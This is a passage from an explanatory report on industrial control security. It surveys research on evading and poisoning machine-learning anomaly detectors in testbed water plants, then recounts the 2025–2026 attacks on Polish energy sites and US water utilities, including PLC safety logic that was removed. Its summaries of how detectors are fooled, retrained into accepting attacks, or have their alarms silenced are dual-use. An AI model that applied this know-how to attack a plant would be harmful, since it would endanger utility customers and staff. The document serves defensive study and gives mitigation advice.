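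## 2018 to 2026: deceiving the anomaly detectors

Running a detector in a plant for several months would reveal its false alarms, but not how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. Most of the recorded attacks on SWaT and WADI do not test this either, because the people who staged them were trying to overflow tanks and burst pipes rather than deceive a neural network.

Researchers have since studied attackers who try to deceive anomaly detectors. In evasion, the attacker alters the data that a trained detector receives so that an attack looks normal. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data the detector learns from so that it later treats the attack as normal. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites evasion studies from 2017 and 2018, including one in which researchers hid attacks from detectors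 in a simulated chemical plant. Both methods work in experiments, sometimes with only a few falsified sensors. The results depend heavily on how many readings the attacker can change and on whether the false values also reach the controllers.

### Why a detector accepts false data that looks normal

If a plant under attack and a healthy plant deliver the same readings, a detector gives them the same error score, as a power grid's state estimator would. A learned detector can also miss false readings that a healthy plant would not produce, because it may have learned only some of the ways the plant's readings depend on one another.

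An attacker who freezes the tank's level reading while the tank fills must also falsify the flow readings, as in the earlier example. If the flow readings stay true, the attacker must instead report a level that rises just fast enough to keep the error below the threshold. Each true reading that still reaches the detector limits which false readings the attacker can send undetected.

The attacker's position also affects which systems receive false values. Those inserted between the sensor and the PLC reach both the PLC and the detector, while an attacker between the PLC and the SCADA server can deceive the detector alone and damage the process by other means.

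Experiments also differ in what the attacker knows. In a "white-box" test the attacker has a copy of the detector and can try out false readings on it in private. In a "black-box" test the attacker has no copy and relies on recordings of normal operation, which an intruder could collect by listening to the network.

### Hiding an attack behind one controller's readings

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of access. They placed the attacker between the PLCs and the SCADA server and used an autoencoder as the detector. They used the recorded attacks from the WADI dataset but re-simulated those from the BATADAL competition, because its organisers had already disguised some of the originals.

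Their white-box attacker searched for values within each sensor's normal range that lowered the error score. Their black-box attacker trained a separate neural network on normal data and used it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The researchers compared both with a plain replay of earlier readings. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack time it flagged.

| Readings the attacker can alter | Method | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
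|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one PLC | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one PLC | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one PLC | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those of one PLC, without seeing any others | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who can alter every reading does not need machine learning, because replaying recorded readings works at least as well. The more sophisticated methods matter for an attacker who controls only part of the plant. On WADI, falsifying four of the 82 sensors cut the detector's recall to 0.12.

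Erba and colleagues conclude that a replay causes more alarms than no concealment unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings. Values recorded on another day do not fit the true readings around them. But in their own results, replaying one PLC's readings on BATADAL lowered the recall from 0.60 to 0.36, almost as much as the other methods. A partial replay probably exposes the attack only if the attacker replays the wrong readings.

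On WADI, the black-box attacker needed only 16 hours of normal recordings to bring the recall down to 0.24 when it could alter every reading. Once trained, the attacker's network produced each set of false readings in about five milliseconds, well within the one second between WADI's recordings. The same network deceived a recurrent and a convolutional detector on BATADAL, although the researchers had not designed it for either.

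At a recall of 0.12, the detector still flags 12% of the attack time, or 72 seconds of a ten-minute attack if the alarms are spread evenly across attacks, and one alarm may be all an operator needs to notice the attack. The averages do not show how many attacks raised no alarm.

The researchers also manipulated the real process on the WADI testbed in five ways during a live test. The detector detected four of the unconcealed manipulations, but none when either method was used to conceal them. A live test gives stronger evidence than recorded data, but the attacker in this one could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the alteration instead of intercepting the data on the network.

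### What a copy of the detector is worth

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues gave the attacker the harder goal of avoiding any alarm throughout an attack. They trained a recurrent network on SWaT and counted the recording's 36 attacks as 34 because two pairs ran back to back.

| | Detector watches 12 sensors | Detector watches 26 sensors and actuators |
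|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that the attacker could hide | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of signals falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also passed a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

The attacker in these tests had a copy of the detector, its thresholds and a forecast of the plant's behavior that was perfect except for random sensor noise. That noise caused all three failures. The forecast matters because the detector bases its predictions on past readings, including false ones, so a value that removes the current error can create a larger one a few seconds later.

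Attacks that disturbed more of the plant were harder to hide. Hiding an attack that showed up in fewer than six of the 12 sensors required falsifying 1.4 sensors on average, while hiding one that showed up in six or more required falsifying 5.63. Replays against the larger detector needed more than ten signals on average and failed to hide six attacks.

The last row of the table shows what happened when Zizzo and colleagues replaced the detector with a new one, trained with the same design and data, and gave the attacker no chance to adapt. The new detector caught five of the 23 hidden attacks in the smaller version and 12 of the 27 in the larger one. Retraining a detector or keeping it secret therefore helps, but a plant that relied on this alone would still have missed more than half of the hidden attacks. The black-box results on WADI and BATADAL suggest that this is because the attacker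 can exploit the plant's normal behaviour, which any detector has to accept and an operator cannot easily change or conceal.

### A constant value that a person would notice

Some detectors accept much cruder falsifications. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four detectors from leading security conferences with false sensor values that an attacker could prepare in advance, without a copy of the detector or a model of the plant. One falsification repeatedly reported each sensor's long-term average.

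| Detector | What it checks | Recall without falsification | Recall with constant averages | Recall with full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern analysis | The history of one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules | Relations among sensors and actuators | 0.47 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Autoregression | Recent readings from one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | Below 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | Three sensors, now and 100 time steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

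The rule-based detector failed because many of its rules apply only after an event. For example, a rule might require the flow to rise after a pump starts. If the readings never change, no pump appears to start, so the detector has nothing to check and classifies the apparently stopped plant as normal. Falsifying four of the 43 signals was enough to reduce its recall to 0.01.

Erba and Tippenhauer note that people could detect these falsifications. The detection programs miss a clue that would be obvious on a trend chart, so a detector won't necessarily flag everything an attentive person would notice.

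The support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data, resisted everything except replay. Replaying two of its three sensors still left its recall at 0.77. The researchers removed parts of it to find out why. Without the later readings, a constant value reduced its recall to zero. With only one sensor, every falsification succeeded. A version trained without examples of attacks resisted as well as the original. The protection therefore came from simultaneously checking how sensors relate to one another and how they change over time.

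The comparison between detectors is less reliable than this explanation. The support vector machine monitored only three sensors in a simulation. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the other detectors from published descriptions and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI.

### When the controller receives the same false reading

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) came to the opposite conclusion about neural networks in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. They found their detectors robust even against an attacker who knew everything about them. The results differ mainly because of the attacker's position in their tests, where the same false reading had to both deceive the detector and make the controller do something harmful.

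The researchers started from a SWaT attack in which a falsely high level reading makes the controller drain a tank too far. When the detector monitored only that level, they could create a false reading that stayed high and still passed. When the detector also monitored one related signal, their search produced a reading that looked normal but no longer drained the tank. When they also limited the size of the alteration, every attempt failed.

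This result is compatible with those of Erba and colleagues, because an attacker who sends one value to the controller and another to the detector does not face the same trade-off. A plant could try to impose this trade-off by feeding the detector from the controller's own input signals over a separate connection, so that an intruder on the SCADA network cannot send them different values. A compromised PLC could still falsify the signals it passes on.

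Kravchik and Shabtai tried only attacks from the recording and used the detector's own model to predict how the plant would respond. A plant may behave differently in conditions the model wasn't trained on, and they may have missed a reading that would have served both purposes.

Later work has looked for harmful actions that need little disguise. *Baiting AI* (January 2026) describes a program that learns to choose actions by weighing their immediate impact against the chance of detection. In simulated industrial settings, it evaded several kinds of deep-learning detector by staying within normal variation. The damage such mild actions can do will differ from plant to plant. They are unlikely to overflow a tank in 40 minutes, but slow wear on machinery, as in Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuges, might be enough for a patient attacker.

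### Physical rules as a second check

Many plants' controllers already contain simple rules. One rule in SWaT requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the first tank's level falling to 500 millimetres. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such rules can catch data designed to deceive a neural network.

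The attacker could alter every sensor and actuator value and had a copy of the recurrent detector. The attack reduced the detector's accuracy on SWaT from 89% to 29% when the detector was used without the 23 rules. The rules then caught 88% of the altered data. One rule, about two pumps and a chemical sensor, caught most of it, and seven rules were never broken.

The next version of the attack searched for combinations of valve and pump states that broke no rule. It could not read the rules, but it could test any combination to learn whether it broke one. The altered data then passed the rules, and the detector's accuracy was 40%. Physical rules are therefore a strong defence against an attacker who ignores them, but a much weaker one against an attacker who can test guesses freely. In a working plant, each wrong guess might raise an alarm, unless the attacker could test guesses on a private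 copy of the rules.

The detector's accuracy fell more because of false alarms than because of missed attacks. After the search, it still flagged 76% of the attack time, compared with 86% before any interference, but its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so about six of every seven seconds of alarm were false. The attacker had altered normal data to look abnormal as well as the reverse, which caused the false alarms. These could still help an attacker by leading operators to ignore the detector. Altering only the sensors, by 1%, hid more of the attacks and reduced recall to 0.53.

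Jia and colleagues then tried a form of adversarial training, in which a program is trained on examples of deceptive data. They trained separate classifiers to tell altered data from genuine data. These were almost perfect when the training and test data were altered by the same amount. But on SWaT, a neural network trained on 10% sensor alterations did no better than guessing on 1% alterations.

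The researchers concluded that such defences generalise poorly, though some of their results were better. On SWaT, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) recognised all four levels of alteration if it had trained on the smallest one. On WADI, it did so whichever level it had trained on. Starting with the subtlest examples therefore seems sensible. The tests did not include an attacker who knows about the new classifier and tries to deceive it too, and the search that beat the rules shows how much such a second attempt can change the results.

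Erba and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors trained only on normal data cannot use adversarial training in the usual way, because they have no category for attacks. The extra classifier avoids this problem but, like any system that learns from examples, it may recognise only the deceptions it was trained on.

### Learned detectors in power grids

In a power grid, the control centre can run a learned detector alongside the residual test, and false data must then pass both. Small changes to every reading, like those in the SWaT tests, would often fail the residual test. For example, adding 0.05 to all three readings in the earlier three-bus grid makes the flows along the two routes from bus 1 to bus 3 disagree by 0.05. The residual is then 0.029, above the threshold of 0.02.

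The attacker therefore has to choose changes that satisfy a = Hc, or nearly satisfy it. On the 300-bus test grid, even an attacker who controls every meter can freely choose only about 300 values instead of 1,122. An attacker who controls fewer meters has even less freedom.

Like the historical knowledge that Kosut and others proposed using, a learned detector adds a check on whether the resulting state of the grid is usual. Suppose it has learned that bus 2 consumes between 0 and 0.03. The earlier falsification, which made bus 2 appear to consume 0.10, would now raise an alarm. But a smaller one that showed a consumption of 0.03 would still pass both tests, and it would overstate the flow on line 1–2 by 15% instead of 50%.

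Operators can also change the physics that the attacker must imitate. Some grids have devices that adjust a line's reactance, and if operators vary it unpredictably, an attacker with an old version of H produces the kind of mismatch the residual test detects. This is a stronger form of secrecy than hiding a detector, because the true readings change too. But changing the reactance can push power onto less suitable lines, and the defence fails against an intruder who can read each new setting in the control centre.

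### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

Plants change, so many detectors need regular retraining, and Shi and colleagues found that constant updating can make a detector learn a long attack as normal. Kravchik and colleagues studied an attacker who deliberately causes this. The attacker falsifies one sensor's readings, which go to both the controller and the detector. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to shift the readings in steps small enough to raise none. The retrained detector must also continue to accept normal data, or its alarms would expose the attack.

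They tried this on an autoencoder, using seven SWaT attacks in which a false water level makes a tank overflow or run too low. When the detector examined two successive readings at a time, the simpler of two poisoning methods succeeded for all seven attacks, with one to 11 batches of false data. When it examined 30 readings at a time, the method succeeded for six attacks but needed up to 39 batches.

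Poisoning takes time. In tests on artificial signals, the original training data equaled ten batches, and many attacks required several times that amount. During the weeks an attack takes, the plant may change or an operator may notice the drifting sensor. Kravchik and colleagues regard this delay as some built-in protection.

They also tested three defences:

- Halving the alarm threshold made many attacks fail and others slower.
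- Examining longer stretches of data had a similar effect and lowered the detector's F1 score only from about 0.85 to 0.83.
- Running two detectors together, one for short stretches and one for long, raised the number of batches for one attack to 62. Either detector alone had required eight or fewer.

If the original training data covered a week, 62 batches would take about six weeks. However, the researchers tested the pair of detectors only on artificial signals. The lower threshold caused no false alarms on the SWaT recording as they processed it, but it may be hard to use in practice because a threshold that suits one week may not suit the next.

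Attack data can also enter a training set by accident, for example if staff export a month of readings without noticing that it includes an intrusion. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 11 detectors trained on SWaT. In some tests they added attack data equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data, and in others they added random noise. The table shows results for six of the detectors.

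| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares how densely points cluster | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The recurrent autoencoder's score fell by half with the smallest amount of attack data tested, which for most of the detectors was about 46 minutes among 77 hours of normal data. Random noise in the normal readings had little effect. Simple methods did well, as they had on clean data, so operators who cannot be sure their plant's records are clean have a good reason to prefer them.

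The test probably exaggerates the damage to the nearest-neighbour and density methods. For these detectors, the researchers split the recording at random, second by second, so a test reading from an attack could have an almost identical neighbour from the same attack in the contaminated training data, and the detector had in effect learned that attack as normal. Data from an old intrusion in a plant's archive might do much less to hide a new and different one.

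The test was mild in other ways. Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with corrupted records might not have. They also did not design the attack data to do the most harm. They cite earlier work from outside industrial control in which deliberate poisoning distorted principal component analysis, so the method's good result here does not show that it is safe against a skilled attacker.

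### How realistic the attacks are

Most of these experiments use recordings of a plant, which cannot react to false data, so they do not show whether the hidden attack would have damaged anything. Jia and colleagues say they did not investigate whether their deception could be turned into an attack that breaks the plant. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) states that earlier studies adapted public data sets to create a limited number of stealthy attacks, each for a specific detector. Success on SWaT may therefore be weak evidence of success at another plant.

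The same recordings are also the main evidence that the detectors work, so plant owners who dismiss the evasion results because they come from SWaT should be equally cautious about detection scores from SWaT.

The objection about access applies more to some studies than others. Few intruders would have the perfect forecast in the tests by Zizzo and colleagues, or the control over every signal in the tests by Jia and colleagues. The black-box attacker who controls one PLC's communications and has recorded normal traffic is much more plausible. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 spent months inside the power companies' networks, far longer than the 16 hours of recordings that were enough on WADI.

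*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on intrusion detectors that alters when network data arrive, without changing the readings themselves. Digital signatures on the readings would not prevent this, because every value is genuine. The receiver would also have to check a protected time stamp and treat late data as suspicious, which is difficult on networks where delays are common.

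An attacker may not need to deceive the detector. When it monitored only sensors, the recurrent detector in the SWaT tests missed ten of the 34 attacks, even without any concealment. An intruder who reaches the server where the detector runs could switch it off or suppress its alarms, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Subtle evasion is most useful to someone who can falsify part of the data, cannot reach the detector itself, and wants to remain hidden for a long time.

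Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackouts, Triton and the Norsk Hydro attack are not known to have involved deliberate evasion of a learned process detector. Stuxnet's recorded values deceived alarms and control logic, but those used fixed limits and programmed rules. The lack of known cases is weak evidence about the risk, because an attacker can evade a learned detector only where a plant has installed one. Successful evasion would also leave few traces in the detector's records, so investigators would need another measurement of the process to discover it.

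## December 2025 to December 2026: wind farms in Poland and water systems in the United States

From December 2025 to December 2026, attackers blinded operators, and apparently deceived some, using much cruder methods than evading a machine-learning detector. In Poland, they destroyed the devices that send readings from wind and solar farms to the grid companies. In the United States, hackers whom federal agencies link to Iran altered operators' displays and removed alarms from controllers. In July 2026, someone also locked dozens of American water utilities out of their equipment.

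### Thirty farms that the grid companies could not see

Electricity from a wind or solar farm enters the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. The regional grid company monitors it and sends it commands through an RTU. In January 2026, Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which describes how attackers damaged this equipment at 30 or more farms on December 29, 2025.

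At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware that made the RTU restart endlessly, and at others they deleted the RTU's files. They also reset the substations' communication converters, then gave them new passwords and unusable addresses to slow down repairs. At some sites they wiped the local HMI computer, so a repair crew would have had no working screen on site. HMI computers that did not use the installer's usual password were not wiped.

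The attack damaged equipment and cut off the grid companies' readings and remote control, but the farms kept generating. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers had ruined similar converters and also opened the breakers. CERT Polska judges that the intruders in Poland had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

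In two cases the attackers also deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and could not restart. The attempt to disable relays in Ukraine in 2016 had failed. CERT Polska does not say whether other devices still protected the Polish substations. Because the RTU was out of order, a warning about the relays presumably could not have reached the grid company either.

The RTUs had an optional check that accepts new firmware only with a valid digital signature, but nobody had switched it on at the affected farms. The check might not have stopped the attack anyway, because the installed versions had a known flaw that could let attackers bypass it. The attack seems to have been partly automated, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the next ones in the same part of the network.

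On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the wiper. Intruders, probably the same ones, had been in the plant's network on and off since March, taking screenshots and looking through computers that mostly had "scada" in their names. A senior minister later said the day's attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That claim goes further than CERT Polska's findings. The wiper would have destroyed data across the plant's internal network, but it is unclear whether that would have stopped the heat.

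### The heat plant that suspected a contractor

A second, smaller heat and power plant did stop that morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant lost its steam turbine and process water treatment system at about 7:00 a.m. The intruders had stopped the PLCs and set passwords that kept staff from restarting them. The plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

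Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed one of them had made a mistake, and the plant reported the event only for information. Staff at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh had also blamed ordinary faults at first. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the other attacks that day, but it took more than three months to confirm it. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, CERT Polska now recommends reporting unexplained failures as well, which goes further than European rules on reporting incidents.

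Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded the control programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which even the manufacturer could not recover. Resetting the controllers was sensible in freezing weather, but it removed much of the evidence of what the intruders did.

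The intruders left at about 10:10. Their last step inside the plant's systems was to open the SCADA system's web page, probably to see what damage they had done. They then destroyed the device they had entered through. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because one router's event log survived a factory reset.

CERT Polska does not describe what the operators saw on their screens. The intruders reset seven converters and three network switches, which would have cut off some readings, so the operators probably lost part of their view of the plant. The staff could tell without any display that the turbine had stopped, but they were wrong about the cause.

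The intruders reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile data network that a grid company used for its remote equipment. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this path. The network let any connected device contact any other, which is common in Poland. CERT Polska advises plants to trust such a network no more than the internet. That same summer, US agencies recommended private mobile networks as one way to protect equipment from attackers on the internet, but this advice is sound only if the network keeps its customers' devices apart.

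### Which Russian group attacked Poland

CERT Polska looked mainly at the hacked servers and routers through which the attackers connected. These largely matched the ones used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The FBI has linked that group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service.

Two security companies pointed instead to Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence and to the earlier attacks on Ukraine's grid. The Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* reports that ESET attributed the use of the wiper, DynoWiper, to Sandworm with moderate confidence. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid* reports that Dragos attributed the attack with medium confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps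 with Sandworm.

CERT Polska had also compared the wiper with Sandworm's tools and found the similarities too general to show whether Sandworm was responsible. A second wiper, used in an attack on a manufacturing company, did not help identify the attackers because an AI model had probably written much of it.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because two groups can use the same hacked router and a programmer can imitate another group's wiper. Sandworm is a natural suspect because it has a long record of destructive attacks, while this would be the first one publicly attributed to Static Tundra, but that record is not evidence about this attack. The two groups might also have worked together, and CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part.

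The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that on July 13, 2026, the United Kingdom and the European Union formally blamed Center 16 and imposed joint sanctions. Their statement agrees with CERT Polska's analysis and is now the official position. The governments may have had intelligence that the companies lacked, but outsiders cannot check it the way they can compare malware samples.

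According to The Record, CERT Polska did not say in its follow-up who attacked the smaller heat plant. But the intruders came through one of the compromised wind farms and disabled the converters in the same way, which strongly suggests that the same people were responsible.

### False displays and disabled alarms in the United States

On April 7, 2026, six US agencies warned that a group affiliated with Iran was tampering with PLCs reachable from the internet. The warning, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A, 2026), covers attacks since at least March on local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The attackers copied project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, and manipulated data on HMI and SCADA displays. The agencies thought the attacks had escalated in response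 to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

On July 22, the FBI and its partners updated the advisory to add that the attackers had changed and deleted parts of controllers' programs, which disabled critical shutdowns and alarms. Systems could then enter unsafe conditions without any warning to operators.

The update describes one altered program without naming the victim. The attackers kept the instructions that ran the equipment but added others that overrode the safety instructions. A program altered this way would still fill and empty the tank in the earlier examples, but it would no longer close the inlet valve when the level reached 80 or raise an alarm at 95.

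Copying the project files first would have made this much easier, because an attacker can study a copied program at leisure and find out which instructions protect the equipment. Green and colleagues had warned that an intruder needs files of this kind to do more than cause obvious disruption.

The agencies give much less detail about the falsified displays and do not report any of the false values. The attackers may have shown a believable water level, a meaningless number or a political message, but only a believable level would deceive an operator for long. The advisory classifies the falsified displays under MITRE's general category of data manipulation rather than its separate category for manipulation of view in industrial systems. If the false values were believable, these attacks would be the most important known case of deceived operators since Stuxnet.

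Some victims had their operations disrupted and lost money, but the agencies do not give amounts or describe any injuries or physical damage. They also do not say whether any plant became unsafe while its alarms were off, or whether the false displays and the disabled alarms occurred at the same sites.

### How a missing alarm deceives an operator who sees true numbers

An operator can be misled by a screen even when every number on it is correct. Suppose a control room displays 300 readings and each takes two seconds to check. Checking them all takes ten minutes, so operators rely on the alarm list and assume that an empty list means every reading is within its limits. If an attacker has removed the instructions that check those limits, the list stays empty whatever the readings are, as FirstEnergy's alarm list did by accident in 2003.

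In the earlier example, the tank's level reaches the alarm mark five minutes before the tank overflows. An operator who checks all the readings every ten minutes could miss those five minutes. The level is above the warning mark of 80 for 20 minutes, so the operator would probably see it once or twice. But without a colour change or a sound, the operator would have to remember that 85 is too high for this tank.

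The change can also go unnoticed for months. If the level normally moves between 30 and 75, the altered program behaves exactly like the original, so an anomaly detector that watches the readings would find nothing wrong. The danger comes when a valve sticks or a pump fails to stop, which may happen without further action by the attacker.

A small water utility may have no separate safety system of the kind that Triton targeted, and the PLC that runs the pumps may also handle the automatic shutdown and the alarm. An attacker who alters that PLC's program can then disable both the shutdown and the alarm that would have alerted an operator.

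An alarm that the SCADA server calculates from the reading itself would still work if only the PLC's program had changed. Staff can also send a test signal above the limit and check that the valve closes and the alarm sounds. MITRE's proposed search for readings that crossed a limit without an alarm would find the problem too, but only after the level had first become dangerous.

### CyberAv3ngers: from defaced screens to safety logic

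The advisory compares these attacks with an earlier campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. From November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, all from one manufacturer and some at water utilities. It replaced the normal display with an ideological message, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). An operator who sees such a message loses the readings but at least knows somebody has attacked the plant.

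On November 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). The report describes CyberAv3ngers' move from highly visible defacement to manipulating safety controls, with targets in the water and energy sectors of the United States and the United Kingdom. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) adds that the group now targets equipment from several manufacturers instead of one.

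According to IntelFusions' summary, the group rented and rotated more than 65 servers over 18 months and equipped them with the commercial software that engineers use to program PLCs. Because the group did not need its own malware, its connections could look like an engineer's ordinary work, and antivirus software would have had nothing to detect.

Unit 42 cites reporting by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for the altered safety logic, so its account of that change is not fully independent of the federal agencies'. Unit 42 goes further than the agencies by identifying the attackers as CyberAv3ngers. In their advisory, the agencies blame an Iranian-affiliated group and call its methods similar to those of CyberAv3ngers.

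The change since 2023 may also be less abrupt than it sounds. The FBI and its partners noted in July that the earlier attackers, too, had replaced controllers' programs with their own code. The care taken to keep a plant working normally while removing its protection seems to be new. The only public evidence of this is the one altered program, which does not show how often the group can do it.

### July 2026: locked out of the controllers

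On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater systems in more than 30 communities in Minnesota, as Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* reports. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice with the Environmental Protection Agency, states that the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses. This left the utilities unable to monitor or control the connected equipment.

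The consequences depended on what each controller did. If a controller only reported readings, the utility could no longer see them, but the pumps kept running. Equipment could malfunction if the controller also operated it. The FBI reports that some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. The severity of an incident also depended on whether the utility could switch to manual operation.

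CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation in an alert on the same day. Pressure in a water main normally keeps groundwater out. When the pressure falls, untreated water can seep in through leaks, so a utility that has lost pressure, or cannot tell whether it has, may ask customers to boil their water as a precaution. The notices do not mean that any water was contaminated, and neither agency reported contamination or illness.

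Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reports that some utilities took their systems offline when they switched to manual mode. Operators therefore probably lost sight of their systems partly because utilities chose to disconnect them as a defense, as in Ukraine in 2015.

The FBI also noticed that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. An attacker who learns how to reach one customer of such a company may be able to reach the others with little extra work. This could explain how so many small towns in one state lost control within two days. CISA warned that even well-run utilities might have mobile modems that a supplier had installed and nobody had recorded.

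In late August CISA gave the first national figure, saying it had observed malicious activity in July "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, as quoted in CPO Magazine's *CISA*. Some outlets reported this as more than 100 utilities, as in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). But one utility can have several exposed systems, and attackers do not succeed against every system they target. The number of utilities that lost view of their systems could be well below 100, or higher if some did not report it.

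CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports 152,000 public water systems in the United States, so CISA's figure is fewer than one in a thousand. Alger (2026), in *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month*, counts at least 12 affected states but writes that the attacks caused no significant disruption. This is a fair description of the country as a whole, but not of a town with low pressure and a boil-water notice. The agencies have not published how many notices utilities issued, how many people the notices affected or how long manual operation lasted.

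### One campaign or two?

The evidence that the agencies published on the July lockouts differs in several ways from what they published on the activity in AA26-097A, though news reports often treat the two as one story. The lockouts began four days after the agencies updated that advisory.

| | Cases in AA26-097A | Lockouts of late July |
|---|---|---|
| Known start | March 2026 or earlier | July 26 or 27, 2026 |
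| Victims | Local governments, water and energy | Water and wastewater |
| Controllers | Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens models | Two other Rockwell series |
| Main tampering | Altered programs and displays | Changed passwords and addresses |
| Effect on operators | False data or missing alarms | No readings, often no control |
| Whom the agencies blame | A group affiliated with Iran | Nobody by name |

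Altered project files connect the two cases. At least one organisation in the July wave found them at several of its sites, and the advisory describes the same kind of tampering. The attackers also used internet-exposed controllers in both cases, but that is a weak link, because any group can look for exposed controllers, and locking people out of them takes much less understanding of a plant than removing its alarms. CISA's count covers all of July and could include victims of both, so it does not help to separate the two.

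Iran was suspected from the start. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, describes a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran but contained no direct evidence that Iran was behind the Minnesota attacks. Three weeks later, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still called Iran-linked groups suspects.

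By December 4, the journalist Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, was describing CyberAv3ngers as the hackers behind the earlier attacks on US water utilities, but the July notices from the FBI and CISA name no country. Iranian responsibility is plausible given the timing and the choice of targets, but the agencies have officially tied Iran only to the cases in the advisory.

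The July wave is good evidence that attackers can blind many small utilities at once, but it provides little evidence about their ability to deceive operators. The advisory is better evidence of that ability, though it gives fewer details.

### How an altered program comes to light

Utilities that lost access to their controllers in July could discover the problem as soon as they tried to use them, but an altered program gives no such signal. The organisation that reported changed project files to the FBI had noticed that the programs at several sites did not match what it expected. The FBI does not explain what prompted the check. It may have been the lockouts, in which case an attacker who changed the programs without locking anyone out might have escaped notice.

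The agencies do not explain how the victims in AA26-097A discovered their false displays or missing alarms either. They learned of the attacks by working with organisations that had been hit, so their evidence leaves out any organisation that has not noticed an attack. For example, a utility whose tank has stayed within its normal range has had no reason to notice that its alarm is gone.

The FBI and its partners advise utilities to compare the program running on each PLC, including any reused modules, with a known good copy. Comparing similar sites can also help, unless the attacker made the same change at all of them. Engineers have reason to make the comparison from a trusted computer, because Stuxnet returned a clean copy of the program to anyone who checked from an infected one.

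Backups can contain the altered program too. If an attacker changes a controller's program in March and the utility keeps only its last three monthly backups, all three will contain the change by July, and restoring any of them would bring it back. The second Polish heat plant recovered quickly from its backups, but they would not have helped if the intruders had altered the programs before the plant copied them.

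Some PLCs have a physical switch, like the key at Petro Rabigh, that blocks remote changes to the program. The agencies recommend keeping it in the run position. They also warn utilities to check the program before turning the switch, because the switch would also protect a program that an attacker had already changed.

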